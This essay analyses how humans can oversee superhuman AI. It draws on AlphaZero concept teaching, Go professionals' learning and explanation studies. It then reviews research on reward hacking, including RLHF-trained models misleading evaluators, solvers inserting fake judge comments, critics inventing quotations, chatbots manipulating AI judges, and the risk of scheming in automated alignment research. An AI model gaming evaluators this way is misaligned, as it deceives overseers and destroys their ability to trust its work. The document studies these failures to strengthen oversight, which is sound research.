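Move 37 doesn't allow the strongest kind of check, a certificate, which needs both a precise claim and a proof short enough for a computer to check. The rules of Go are exact, so someone could write "this move keeps a winning position" as a formal statement. But a proof would have to deal with every good reply by Lee, every good answer to those replies and so on, and nobody knows how to make it short enough.

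A developer can ask an AI system for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in order. But a program that deletes the whole list also meets that requirement, because an empty list is in order. The developer therefore has to add that the output must contain the same items as the input. *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that a proof about the program's text also doesn't cover the compiler that turns the text into something a computer can run.

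A formal statement rarely covers what matters in a medical decision. A proof could show that a program calculates doses according to a formula, but not that the formula is right for human bodies. Doctors can look for contradictions, for example by asking an AI system to assess the same patient twice with the details in a different order, but they still need trials to find out whether a treatment works.

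A corporate strategy has no formal statement to prove. Suppose an AI system advises a company to close its most profitable shops because of a pattern in customer behaviour that its managers have no concept of. The managers can check the arithmetic and whether the sales forecast fits the staffing plan. They can also have a second AI system argue for keeping the shops open, which might reveal that the plan depends on that one pattern. They would then know which claim to question, but to decide whether to believe it, they would still need to understand the pattern or test it in a few shops.

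## Teaching evaluators the missing concept

Some researchers want to teach people concepts that only the AI systems have. Managers who understood the pattern behind an AI system's strange advice, for example, could judge the advice themselves. An evaluator who has learned a concept can also use it to judge later actions, including ones that misapply it, whereas a certificate settles only the claim it proves. Schut and colleagues tried this approach by extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero and teaching them to four grandmasters.

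### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into thousands of numbers, z, before it rates the moves. Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a set of weights, v, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score, v · z, for how strongly the concept is present in the position. The method will miss any concept that the network doesn't store in this additive form.

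Nobody has labels for concepts that people don't know, so the researchers relied on AlphaZero's own preferences. When AlphaZero searches from a position, it prefers one line of play and rates others as worse. The researchers looked for weights that satisfy

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activity after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the activity after t moves of a worse one. The preferred line has more of the concept, unless the concept is something the line avoids, such as the loss of a piece, in which case the inequality is reversed. Many sets of weights pass this test, so the researchers favoured those that use few of the network's numbers.

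In their 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues first tested the approach on concepts people already have. Weights for the presence of a particular piece put new positions in the right order at least 95% of the time. For the concepts the chess engine Stockfish uses to evaluate positions, the figure was only about 75%, so some of the extracted concepts may be quite noisy.

To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one considerably stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the candidate concepts by whether they could be taught. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. It improved much more than a student trained on random positions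 from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The last filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's weights from patterns of activity in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates survived both filters. Many candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so this doesn't mean that 98% of what AlphaZero knows is unteachable.

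### Four grandmasters and thirteen concepts

All four grandmasters had won world championship titles. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved four new puzzles per concept. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and last phases at random. They never named or described the concepts.

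| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The preprint lists 36 puzzles for each of the first three grandmasters and 48 for the fourth, but these totals include the teaching phase, so each score is based on only 12 to 16 puzzles. The version published in 2025 gives the last score as 7 of 15, which would be 47%, but still reports a gain of 6 percentage points.

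In one puzzle, a grandmaster playing White moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first played it to g5, which tempts Black to drive it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn in front of Black's king is now weaker. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. That trade normally loses, and it would lose here too if the pawn were not on h6, but with the pawn there White is better. The grandmaster then called the bishop move "clever", and went from solving none of the four puzzles for this concept to solving two of four.

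Another grandmaster failed to learn a concept about giving up material for space. In the final phase, the player considered AlphaZero's pawn advance but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move that held on to the extra material. AlphaZero rated the rook as badly placed there and kept pushing the pawn.

Overall, scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But that standard error seems too small for those counts. If we treat the thirteen concepts as a simple sample, it must be at least about 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero instead of 7, so it is probably real but much less certain.

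The study also had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from learning the specific concepts. Suppose each puzzle has one natural move and two strange ones, and AlphaZero always chooses a strange one. A player who always picks the natural move scores 0%. After a dozen examples, the same player might start picking strange moves, and would score 50% without learning any concept. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely for players who routinely look for unusual ideas. They compared their AI student with one trained on random positions, and could have made the same comparison with a second group of grandmasters.

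Another problem is that the researchers marked an answer correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. In the final phase, grandmasters often mentioned that move in their notes but chose another, and their answer counted as wrong even if the chosen move was just as good. But a grandmaster who had learned one of AlphaZero's mistakes would have gained marks for it. A separately trained engine could have judged how good the moves were. This matters for oversight because an evaluator taught only by the AI system may stop being an independent check on it.

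The concept also applied in every puzzle, so the puzzles never tested whether the grandmasters could reject actions that only look like good uses of it. Evaluators need to be able to do this as well as recognise when a concept applies.

### New words for machine concepts

Puzzles can teach a concept without naming it, but people find it hard to discuss something that has no name. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words for concepts that people and machines don't yet share. Chess players can discuss a position quickly because words such as "fork" and "pin" save them from describing each pattern from scratch.

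A language model stores each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a model and trained only the embeddings of those words, using examples of preferred answers. People could put one new word in an ordinary request to control the length of the model's answers, and another to get more varied answers. A third word stood for the model's own standard for a good answer. People could see what that standard was by asking the model for answers that fitted the word.

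Only the third word conveys a concept from the machine to people, which is what an evaluator needs. People would still have to work out its meaning from examples, much as the grandmasters did. The researchers accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it, and that a new word helps only if the learner can grasp its meaning.

Hewitt and colleagues also answer two objections. The first is that ordinary language can already describe anything people can understand. They reply that a long description may be possible, but would be as awkward as defining a house every time someone mentioned one. The second is that larger models will come to share human concepts anyway. They reply that the gap between human and AI concepts may have narrowed as AI approached human ability, but will probably widen as AI surpasses it.

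A new word can also stop evaluators from assuming they already know what a concept means. When Schut and colleagues compared the concept behind the bishop move with familiar ones, they found a link to "space", meaning room for the pieces to move. An evaluator who labelled the concept "space" might think there was nothing to learn and keep overlooking the queen sacrifice.

### What Go professionals learned

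The best evidence on whether people learn from superhuman AI over several years comes from Go. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each one, KataGo compared the chance of winning after the professional's move with the chance after its own preferred move. The score was

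quality = 100 − (chance after KataGo's move − chance after the professional's move)

with both chances in per cent. Quality changed little for 66 years and then rose after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top players and strong programs became available.

The researchers also looked at the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. These new moves began to come earlier in the game, and they got better. Before AI, they were on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, and afterwards they were 0.09 points worse. Other moves had improved too, by about 0.60 points.

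Professionals might simply have memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues looked for signs of this in several ways:

- About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and those moves improved too.
- Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21.
- Professionals replied better after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred line.
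- When the researchers added 600,000 AI moves to the record of known play, professionals' moves still looked more original after 2016.

They concluded that memorisation couldn't be the whole explanation.

A competitive Go player disagrees in the essay *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*. The later study stopped at move 60 because an earlier one by some of the same researchers had found improvement only up to that point, but the player says games are rarely decided that early. The player also argues that the tests for memorisation suit chess better than Go, because Go players memorise patterns for one corner or side, and these barely affect each other early on. In one of the player's practice games, the whole-board position was new from move 7, yet the first 36 moves all came from local patterns the players had memorised. Players also know several good moves in each pattern, so they may have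 memorised replies to KataGo's second choice as well as its first.

This is a strong objection to the tests, but the lack of measured improvement after move 60 is weaker evidence than the essay suggests. As the essay points out, one side often has a large lead late in the game, and then even a sizeable mistake barely changes its chance of winning. Real improvement could be hard to detect for the same reason.

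Memorised patterns could still help an evaluator judge actions that fit them. They would help less with an action like move 37, which came within the first 60 moves but depended on stones across the board. How people study may also matter. The earlier study compared players who had access to AI programs with South Korean men who lost it during military service, and found that merely watching an AI's moves may not help much. The essayist, who practises with AI, is constantly tempted to stop thinking while the program is running.

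### When a program explains its moves

An AI system that can explain its moves in words might be a better teacher. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* introduces QUEEN, a small language model that Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected to a strong chess network. QUEEN recommends a move, predicts how play will continue and explains its choice. Its estimated rating is 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on the same scale.

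QUEEN's explanations are less impressive than its play. The language model GPT-5.6-Sol graded them from 1 to 5, and gave QUEEN 4.45 for fluency but only 2.76 for how accurately it used chess ideas. Bhaskar and colleagues think that QUEEN sometimes describes patterns that aren't on the board, and that its training can pass these errors on. The low score may also be partly due to the judge. GPT-5.6-Sol plays about 600 points below QUEEN, so it might mark down ideas that are too advanced for it, and it gave its own explanations the highest mark for chess ideas. Fluency is a poor guide to chess skill, since a small model from earlier research scored 4.94 for fluency but lost all 32 of its games.

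A model whose training rewards only its moves can learn to play well without learning to explain well. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* describes LoGos, a language model that Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) trained on 10 million Go positions with KataGo's analysis, along with Go commentaries and general reasoning examples. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward that depended on the move, the predicted chance of winning and the format of the answer, but not on whether the analysis was true. LoGos plays about as well as human professionals and writes out its reasoning as it plays.

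*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (Chen, Deng and Paullada, 2026) tested whether a version of LoGos understood "atari", one of the first words that Go players learn. A move is atari if it leaves an opposing group with a single empty point next to it, so that the group can be captured on the next turn. The researchers trained the model further on Go terms and then showed it 1,000 pairs of positions. The positions in each pair differed by one stone, so that the same move was atari in one but not in the other. The model was right about both positions in only 14.6% of the pairs. In 58.1%, it called the move atari both times.

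The model preferred bad moves more often when it wrongly called them atari. In the positions where the move wasn't atari, it was also bad, leaving an average winning chance of about 5%, compared with 49% for a better move. When the model called the bad move atari and clearly preferred one of the two, it preferred the bad one 91% of the time, compared with 50% when it didn't use the label. These percentages come from only about 65 and 22 cases, respectively, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the label caused the preference. A student who trusted the model's commentary would still learn the wrong meaning of atari, and might also learn to prefer bad moves.

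Explanations may also reveal little about why a model chose a move. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) asked language models to solve 200 chess endgame puzzles and explain their answers. She then removed direct mentions of the chosen move from GPT-4.1-mini's explanations and asked other models to work out what the move was. An explanation that gives the real reasons for a move should help a reader identify it.

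On a set of 50 puzzles, the model Llama-3.3-70B identified the chosen move 4.7% of the time from the board alone and 7.3% of the time when it also had the edited explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the unedited explanation, which often named the move, it succeeded 68% of the time. Explanations could still mislead a reader. When Parfenova gave another model, Qwen2.5-32B, a brief, plausible explanation taken from a different puzzle, the share of puzzles where it ranked the correct move among its top three fell from 42% to 26%. The fall was about as large with explanations that worked through calculations.

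These models are weak at chess by current standards, and GPT-4.1-mini solved fewer than one puzzle in ten. The test is also indirect, because removing squares and moves from a chess explanation can remove real reasons too. Stronger models may explain themselves better, but evaluators shouldn't take a fluent explanation as evidence of this.

An explanation can be a good lesson even if it doesn't describe how the AI system reached its decision. Commentators invented reasons for many of AlphaGo's moves, and players could learn from any that were true of Go. A lesson is good if it helps learners make better judgements in new cases, as assessed by someone or something other than the teacher. An evaluator who suspects manipulation also needs to know why the system chose the action, which a true lesson about why the action is good can leave out.

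### Strategies too large to explain

Some strategies may have no explanation short enough for a person to learn. Suppose a strategy consists of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such strategies, but fewer than 2⁹⁰¹ explanations of up to 900 bits. So fewer than 1 strategy in 2⁹⁹ has an explanation at least 10% shorter than the full list of decisions.

Unlike random lists, though, successful strategies have structure. AlphaZero plays well in positions it has never seen, so it must have learned regularities that apply beyond its training games. Those regularities might take millions of numbers to write down, but an evaluator might need only the part of the strategy that decides the action in question. This works if a few considerations matter much more than the rest, as the pawn on h6 did.

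Teaching evaluators the missing concept fails if the action depends on a huge number of small considerations. Suppose that 10,000 features of a position each change the chance of winning by 0.01 percentage points, with 5,100 in favour of a move and 4,900 against. The move then gains 2 points, but an explanation that names ten features in its favour accounts for only 0.1 points. Evaluators would need a broader concept that sums up most of the features, and there may not be one. Hewitt and colleagues give an example of behaviour that nobody can yet explain, in which changing one meaningless word in a request can completely change a model's answer.

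Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, tries to derive a limit on understanding from physics. Erasing a bit of information releases at least a small amount of heat, so a mind with limited power can process only a limited amount of information. The limit is approximately

B ≈ P · Δt / (k · T · ln 2)

where P is the power available, Δt the time, k Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. Li concludes that any physical mind must compress the world into reusable concepts. The general idea is plausible, but the limit is far too high to show which explanations people can learn. For a brain that uses about 20 watts at body temperature, it comes to roughly 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, while a long book contains perhaps 10 million bits.

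How much a person can learn is therefore a question for experiments. The grandmaster study is encouraging, but it tested only concepts that another program had already learned, and its participants were among the best players in the world. Less expert evaluators may find the same concepts much harder to learn.

### Examining the people in charge

Teaching takes time, and people who supervise AI research may not try to understand work that AI can do for them. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They expect the volume of AI's work to overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too advanced for experts, although mathematicians were already struggling to follow AI proofs that same month. They also cite randomised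 experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who used AI understood an unfamiliar software library less well.

They propose examining the people as well as the code. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible for it, as in the oral defence of a thesis. Nobody could use AI to answer. No single person would have to know everything, but someone on the team would have to understand each important part.

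The team would need to thoroughly understand the design, what the code does and how the work was done, and be familiar with the main findings and the analysis. They wouldn't have to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field generally understands.

If the team failed, it would have to stop developing that piece of work, and any release that depended on it, until it fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend its permission to release anything and force it to withdraw affected releases. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety regime for leading AI companies that makes continued development depend on staff showing that they understand what they are building. They expect people to study their work more carefully if they might be audited, citing earlier experiments in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked automated advice more thoroughly.

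Auditors would check only a sample, which is enough to catch a widespread problem. If a team doesn't understand 10% of its work, 20 audits have an 88% chance of including at least one such piece. If the share is only 1%, the chance is 18%.

The exemption for model behaviour is realistic, but it leaves out the part most likely to involve a missing concept. Suppose an AI system proposes a strange change to a training method and the resulting model performs better. The team could pass by explaining what the change does and how they tested it, without knowing why it works. The auditors may not know either, and could accept a fluent explanation the team learned from the AI system.

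Auditors could reduce this problem by asking the team to predict the results of a new experiment and then running it, much as the grandmasters had to solve puzzles they hadn't seen. A team that had only memorised an explanation would probably predict badly, and the auditors could check the prediction without having the concept themselves.

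## Whether training against a judgement corrupts it

An auditor can learn a lot about how well a research team understands its work by asking it to predict the result of a new experiment. But if a company started promoting the teams that impressed auditors most, teams would work on impressing auditors, and a good performance would become weaker evidence of understanding. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim for it.

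Developers put an AI system under the same pressure when they train it on a judgement, but over many thousands of attempts. Much of the disagreement about how to supervise AI is over whether a judgement that is informative about an untrained system stays informative once developers train the system to satisfy it.

### Why high scores favour unfamiliar actions

Some of the damage happens even if the system never tries to influence anyone. Suppose evaluators give every action a score, where

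score = true value + error

Across all the actions a system might take, let the true value follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is independent of the true value and also normal, with mean 0 and variance σ². Scores then have variance 1 + σ², and true value contributes 1 of it. So the expected true value of an action that scores s is

E[value | score = s] = s / (1 + σ²)

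Suppose evaluators judge familiar actions fairly well, with σ = 0.5, but unfamiliar ones badly, with σ = 2, because they lack the concepts. A familiar action that scores 3 then has an expected true value of 3 / 1.25 = 2.4, while an unfamiliar action with the same score has an expected true value of 3 / 5 = 0.6. The unfamiliar action would have to score 12 to match the familiar one's expected true value.

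Now let both kinds be equally common, and let the evaluators accept everything that scores above 3. Larger errors spread the scores of unfamiliar actions more widely, so about 9.0% of them pass, compared with 0.36% of familiar ones. The share of accepted actions that are unfamiliar is

8.99 / (8.99 + 0.36) ≈ 96%

The accepted actions have an average score of about 4.0 but an average true value of about 0.9. The evaluators end up choosing almost entirely among the actions they judge least accurately.

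They could correct for this by dividing the scores of unfamiliar actions by 5 and those of familiar ones by 1.25, but only if they knew which actions are unfamiliar in the relevant way and how large their own errors are. An evaluator who lacks a concept may know neither.

### Errors that a system looks for

In this model, choosing more selectively still helps. The best-scoring of 1,000 unfamiliar actions has an expected score of about 7.2 and an expected true value of about 1.4, which is far below its score but much better than the value of an action chosen at random. Training often has worse results than this model predicts, with quality rising for a while and then falling as the score keeps rising.

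One reason is that real errors may not follow a normal distribution. If huge errors are more common than hugely valuable actions, the very highest scores will be nearly all error. A more important reason is that errors in the model are random, whereas a system in training can learn what causes them and produce more of them.

Suppose the system can put its effort into improving an action or into making it look better. A unit of effort put into improvement adds 1 to both the true value and the score, while a unit put into appearances adds k to the score and nothing to the true value. Training favours improvement if k is 0.9, but favours putting all the effort into appearances if k is 1.1. Improvement usually becomes harder as an action gets better, so a system might learn real skills first and turn to appearances once they raise the score more per unit of effort.

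Any corruption from training against a judgement is worse when the evaluator lacks a relevant concept. Improvements that depend on that concept may not raise the score at all, in which case training rewards them less than tricks that raise it only slightly.

### Persuading people who are short of time

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test, with human evaluators, of whether ordinary training on human approval teaches models to mislead people. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because the models were small and other researchers later found serious faults in the training.

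In one task, the language model Llama-2-7B answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Its reward came from a second model that imitated human verdicts. One version of this second model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another from their general preferences between chatbot answers. The researchers then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to decide which answer was right, using the passage, the question and Llama-2-7B's argument.

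The other task was programming. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Ten students with programming experience then had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run their own tests on it. For both tasks, the evaluators judged answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after training, without knowing which were which.

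| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training. The evaluators' error rate in the top row was 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

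The evaluators were still careful, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds on average instead of 540. Its wrong programs often passed every test they wrote, although it had no access to those tests, and its code was harder to read. In the reading task, the trained model invented or selected evidence more convincingly. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct, it misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the original reward caused the problem. They also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly detected a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance here.

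### What the critics found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that faults in the code produced much of this effect. The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before showing it to the model in training. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was given none of the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

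The critics repeated the version with general preferences, using the newer Llama 3.1. They gave both models the full passage and let the model being trained reason before it answered. Chandna and colleagues report that its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they hid the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They don't count this as reward hacking, because they reserve the term for cases where accuracy falls as the reward rises. That definition is narrow, since a reward that rises while a model keeps guessing is still a poor measure of whether its answers are right.

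The critics didn't repeat the human study, and they only briefly explored the programming task, where the code cut off about a third of the problems. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if this cutoff explained most of the programming result. The original team replies there that popular training software often shortens texts, and that hiding the passage imitates evaluators who have no time to read a long source.

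The two sets of results fit the simple model of effort. A system that can't find the right answer can raise its score only by persuading the judge, but one that can find it may do better by being right. Neither experiment covers the case closest to move 37, in which the system knows the answer and its judge can't recognise it. Someone could test this case by showing the passage to the model being trained but not to the model that rewards it.

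Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. Two 2025 studies support this view. In the RLHS shopping study, people gave two chatbots similar first ratings although one served them much worse. In *Machine Bullshit*, approval training raised the share of answers with the top rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On political questions, it also made vague "weasel words" about 10% more common and empty rhetoric about 6%. But these studies too used small Llama models, so they are weak evidence about current models.

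### Can a better judge fix it?

Most of the 2026 experiments in this section replace the human evaluator with an AI judge, which makes longer training affordable. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated the scores given by one large model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct. They trained smaller judges to reproduce those scores, then trained chatbots to get high scores from the smaller judges.

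Before any chatbot was trained against them, the smaller judges all agreed closely with the large model. On a scale where 100 is perfect, agreement was 88 for a judge that scored answers immediately, 90 when the large model also gave that judge written criteria, and 86 for a much smaller judge that reasoned before scoring. Although the judge with written criteria had the highest agreement, chatbots trained on it learned to earn high marks from it while the large model came to rate them badly. Only the chatbots trained on the reasoning judges also earned high marks from the large model.

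When the researchers read those chatbots' answers, they found that the chatbots had appeared to succeed because they had learned to manipulate the judge instead of doing the task. The manipulation still worked on the large model after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which had taken no part in training and compared answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. GPT-4.1 preferred one small chatbot's creative writing to that of a much stronger model about 90% of the time.

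Keeping a judge out of training doesn't make it independent. The reasoning judges had learned from the large model's reasoning and may have picked up its weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that material, the resulting chatbots could still get high scores from their own judge but could no longer get undeserved ones from the large model. That doesn't explain the mistakes of GPT-4.1, which may share weaknesses with many other language models. People could tell that the answers were bad by reading them, but reading would help less with an action justified by a concept they lack.

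### Adding a critic

A critic that exposes tricks would reduce the reward for using them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind with difficult maths questions. A model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family played both solver and critic, and a weaker, fixed model judged whether the solver's final answer was right. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If a fraction r of the votes accepted it, the solver received a reward of r and the critic received 1 − r. Training improved the model in both roles.

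The researchers withheld the correct answers from this training and used them only for testing. With no critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

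With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely related to the truth as before, and accuracy didn't collapse. Peak accuracy on new questions was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Avoiding the collapse matters more than the two-point gain, because developers who have no correct answers to check against can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop training.

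The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments it won nearly every case by writing at great length, until the researchers limited it to 50 to 150 words. Training also led it to argue against correct solutions, even when its instructions told it to confirm them. When the researchers weakened the judge by making it answer briefly without reasoning first, the critic invented quotations and the judge accepted them. Letting the solver reply recovered much of the lost accuracy, bringing it close to what the stronger judge had achieved with a single critique.

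Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to learn to manipulate the judge during training unless developers restrict them. They also describe a similar study by Wells and colleagues in which debate raised accuracy but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. The evidence for a trained critic is promising, but it depends on the details of the rules.

The result also comes from a judge that could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself, so it presumably had most of the relevant concepts. A critic can reduce the reward for a trick only if the judge understands the objection. When the researchers rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, the critic learned slowly. A separate run had shown that it could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so the difficulty was in convincing the judge.

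### The Security Institute's argument

Some developers hope that AI systems will do much of the research needed to make their successors safe. Each generation would gather evidence that the next isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't pursuing a hidden goal. People would combine this evidence into a safety assessment and deploy the new system if the risk looked low enough.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argued that automated alignment could fail disastrously even if no system tried to sabotage the work. They focus on tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge with systematic errors, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a much stronger one.

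People make mistakes on such tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI system's mistakes to be harder to find. The selection effect applies to research papers too, because training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems may also make alien mistakes, which reviewers miss because no human colleague would make them. For example, an AI agent might give a file a name that reveals to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming. Some arguments may also depend on concepts that people lack, so reviewers couldn't find the error even if they looked in the right place.

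The problem is worse when papers come from copies of one model, because the copies share their training and so tend to share assumptions. They can also produce far more papers than anyone can compare. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all support the claim that a new system isn't scheming, but rest on the same unproven theory of how such systems behave.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance beforehand that the system is scheming, and each paper reaches a reassuring result 80% of the time if the system is safe and 40% of the time if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the chance of scheming to

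0.4¹⁰ / (0.4¹⁰ + 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that a scheming system would then look just as reassuring as a safe one. The chance of scheming becomes

(0.9 · 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 · 0.8¹⁰) / (0.9 · 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 · 0.8¹⁰ + 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 9.2%

which is about 90 times higher. Thousands more papers of the same kind couldn't bring it below 9%. Evaluators would have to test the theory itself.

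Other sciences make similar mistakes and usually recover. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance, because deploying a dangerous system is the experiment that would reveal an overoptimistic safety assessment. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the Institute's alignment team, suggests that AI safety research could be harder to automate than research that makes AI more capable, because it lacks tasks where researchers can safely learn from outcomes.

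### Would reviewers simply trust AI less?

A commenter in the online discussion *Automated alignment is harder than you think* expects reviewers to notice some poor work, realise that there must be more, and discount all AI research accordingly. Millions of AI papers might then change reviewers' minds only as much as thousands of human papers would. On this view, lost productivity is the main problem and false confidence is a smaller one.

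This is the same correction as dividing an unfamiliar action's score by 5. It works if reviewers can accurately estimate how unreliable the research is. But they would base that estimate on the mistakes they catch, and approval training reduces those faster than the mistakes they miss. Reviewers might become more trusting as they found fewer mistakes in their samples.

Another commenter, who works on checking the safety of physical AI systems, suggests measuring how many of the relevant situations a test has covered. Engineers can do this without a single overall judgement, and can turn each failure they find into a routine check. That would shrink the part of the problem that nobody can check. The commenter concedes that measuring coverage doesn't help with combining correlated evidence, or with deciding whether a test is relevant to alignment at all.

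Carlsmith gives a more general reason for optimism in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). Much alignment research consists of ordinary experiments, and people have a fairly good record of evaluating ordinary science. This argument is reasonable for results that other teams can reproduce. It is less reassuring about the final step from those results to a claim about a stronger system, which worries Bowkis and colleagues most.

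### Learning from tasks that people can check

Another reply is to avoid training on doubtful judgements. Developers could train a system on tasks whose answers they can check, then rely on it to apply what it learns to tasks whose answers they can't. AlphaGo is an encouraging example, because its value network learned only from finished games but could then evaluate positions that confused professionals.

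In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had devised training methods to reduce faults such as deception and flattery. The best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. It also made models safer in a separate audit of their behaviour over longer conversations, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. If the agents had merely found a way to score well on the original benchmarks, the improvement would probably not have carried over so well.

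The alignment researcher Jan Leike is also optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved*, he recalls that early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, often lied or cheated on tests, but he concludes that alignment increasingly looks solvable. Models have since cheated less on tests, which fits this view.

Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can confirm a skill has carried over to a task unless they can evaluate that task. For example, developers might want an AI system to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because they can check those predictions. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the system may learn to design more tests with the same flaw.

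Exact rewards don't guarantee that a skill will carry over, either. In the maths experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the model trained on correct answers showed a larger gap between its rewards on training questions and on new ones than the models trained on a judge's opinion, though it was still the most accurate on new questions. AlphaGo's value network was also trained on exact rewards, but it misjudged the position after Lee's move 78. Relying on generalisation has the advantage of removing the incentive to please an evaluator, but the model can still make ordinary errors, and evaluators who lack the concept still can't see where they are.

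### Keeping a judgement out of training

Developers can also hold a judgement back and use it only to test the finished system. The table compares how well this would work for each method.

| Judgement | How a system could game it | What keeps it independent of the system | Can developers use it only as a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate approval | Persuade or flatter the evaluator | Evaluators who can find the answer in another way | Yes, but the test evaluators may share the weaknesses of those used in training |
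| Outcome feedback | Tamper with the measurement, or exploit what it leaves out | Measurements the system can't affect | Yes, if developers keep some measurements secret |
| Hindsight evaluation | Produce results that look good, or hide better alternatives | Real consequences, or a simulator the system can't influence | Yes, if they can afford to wait |
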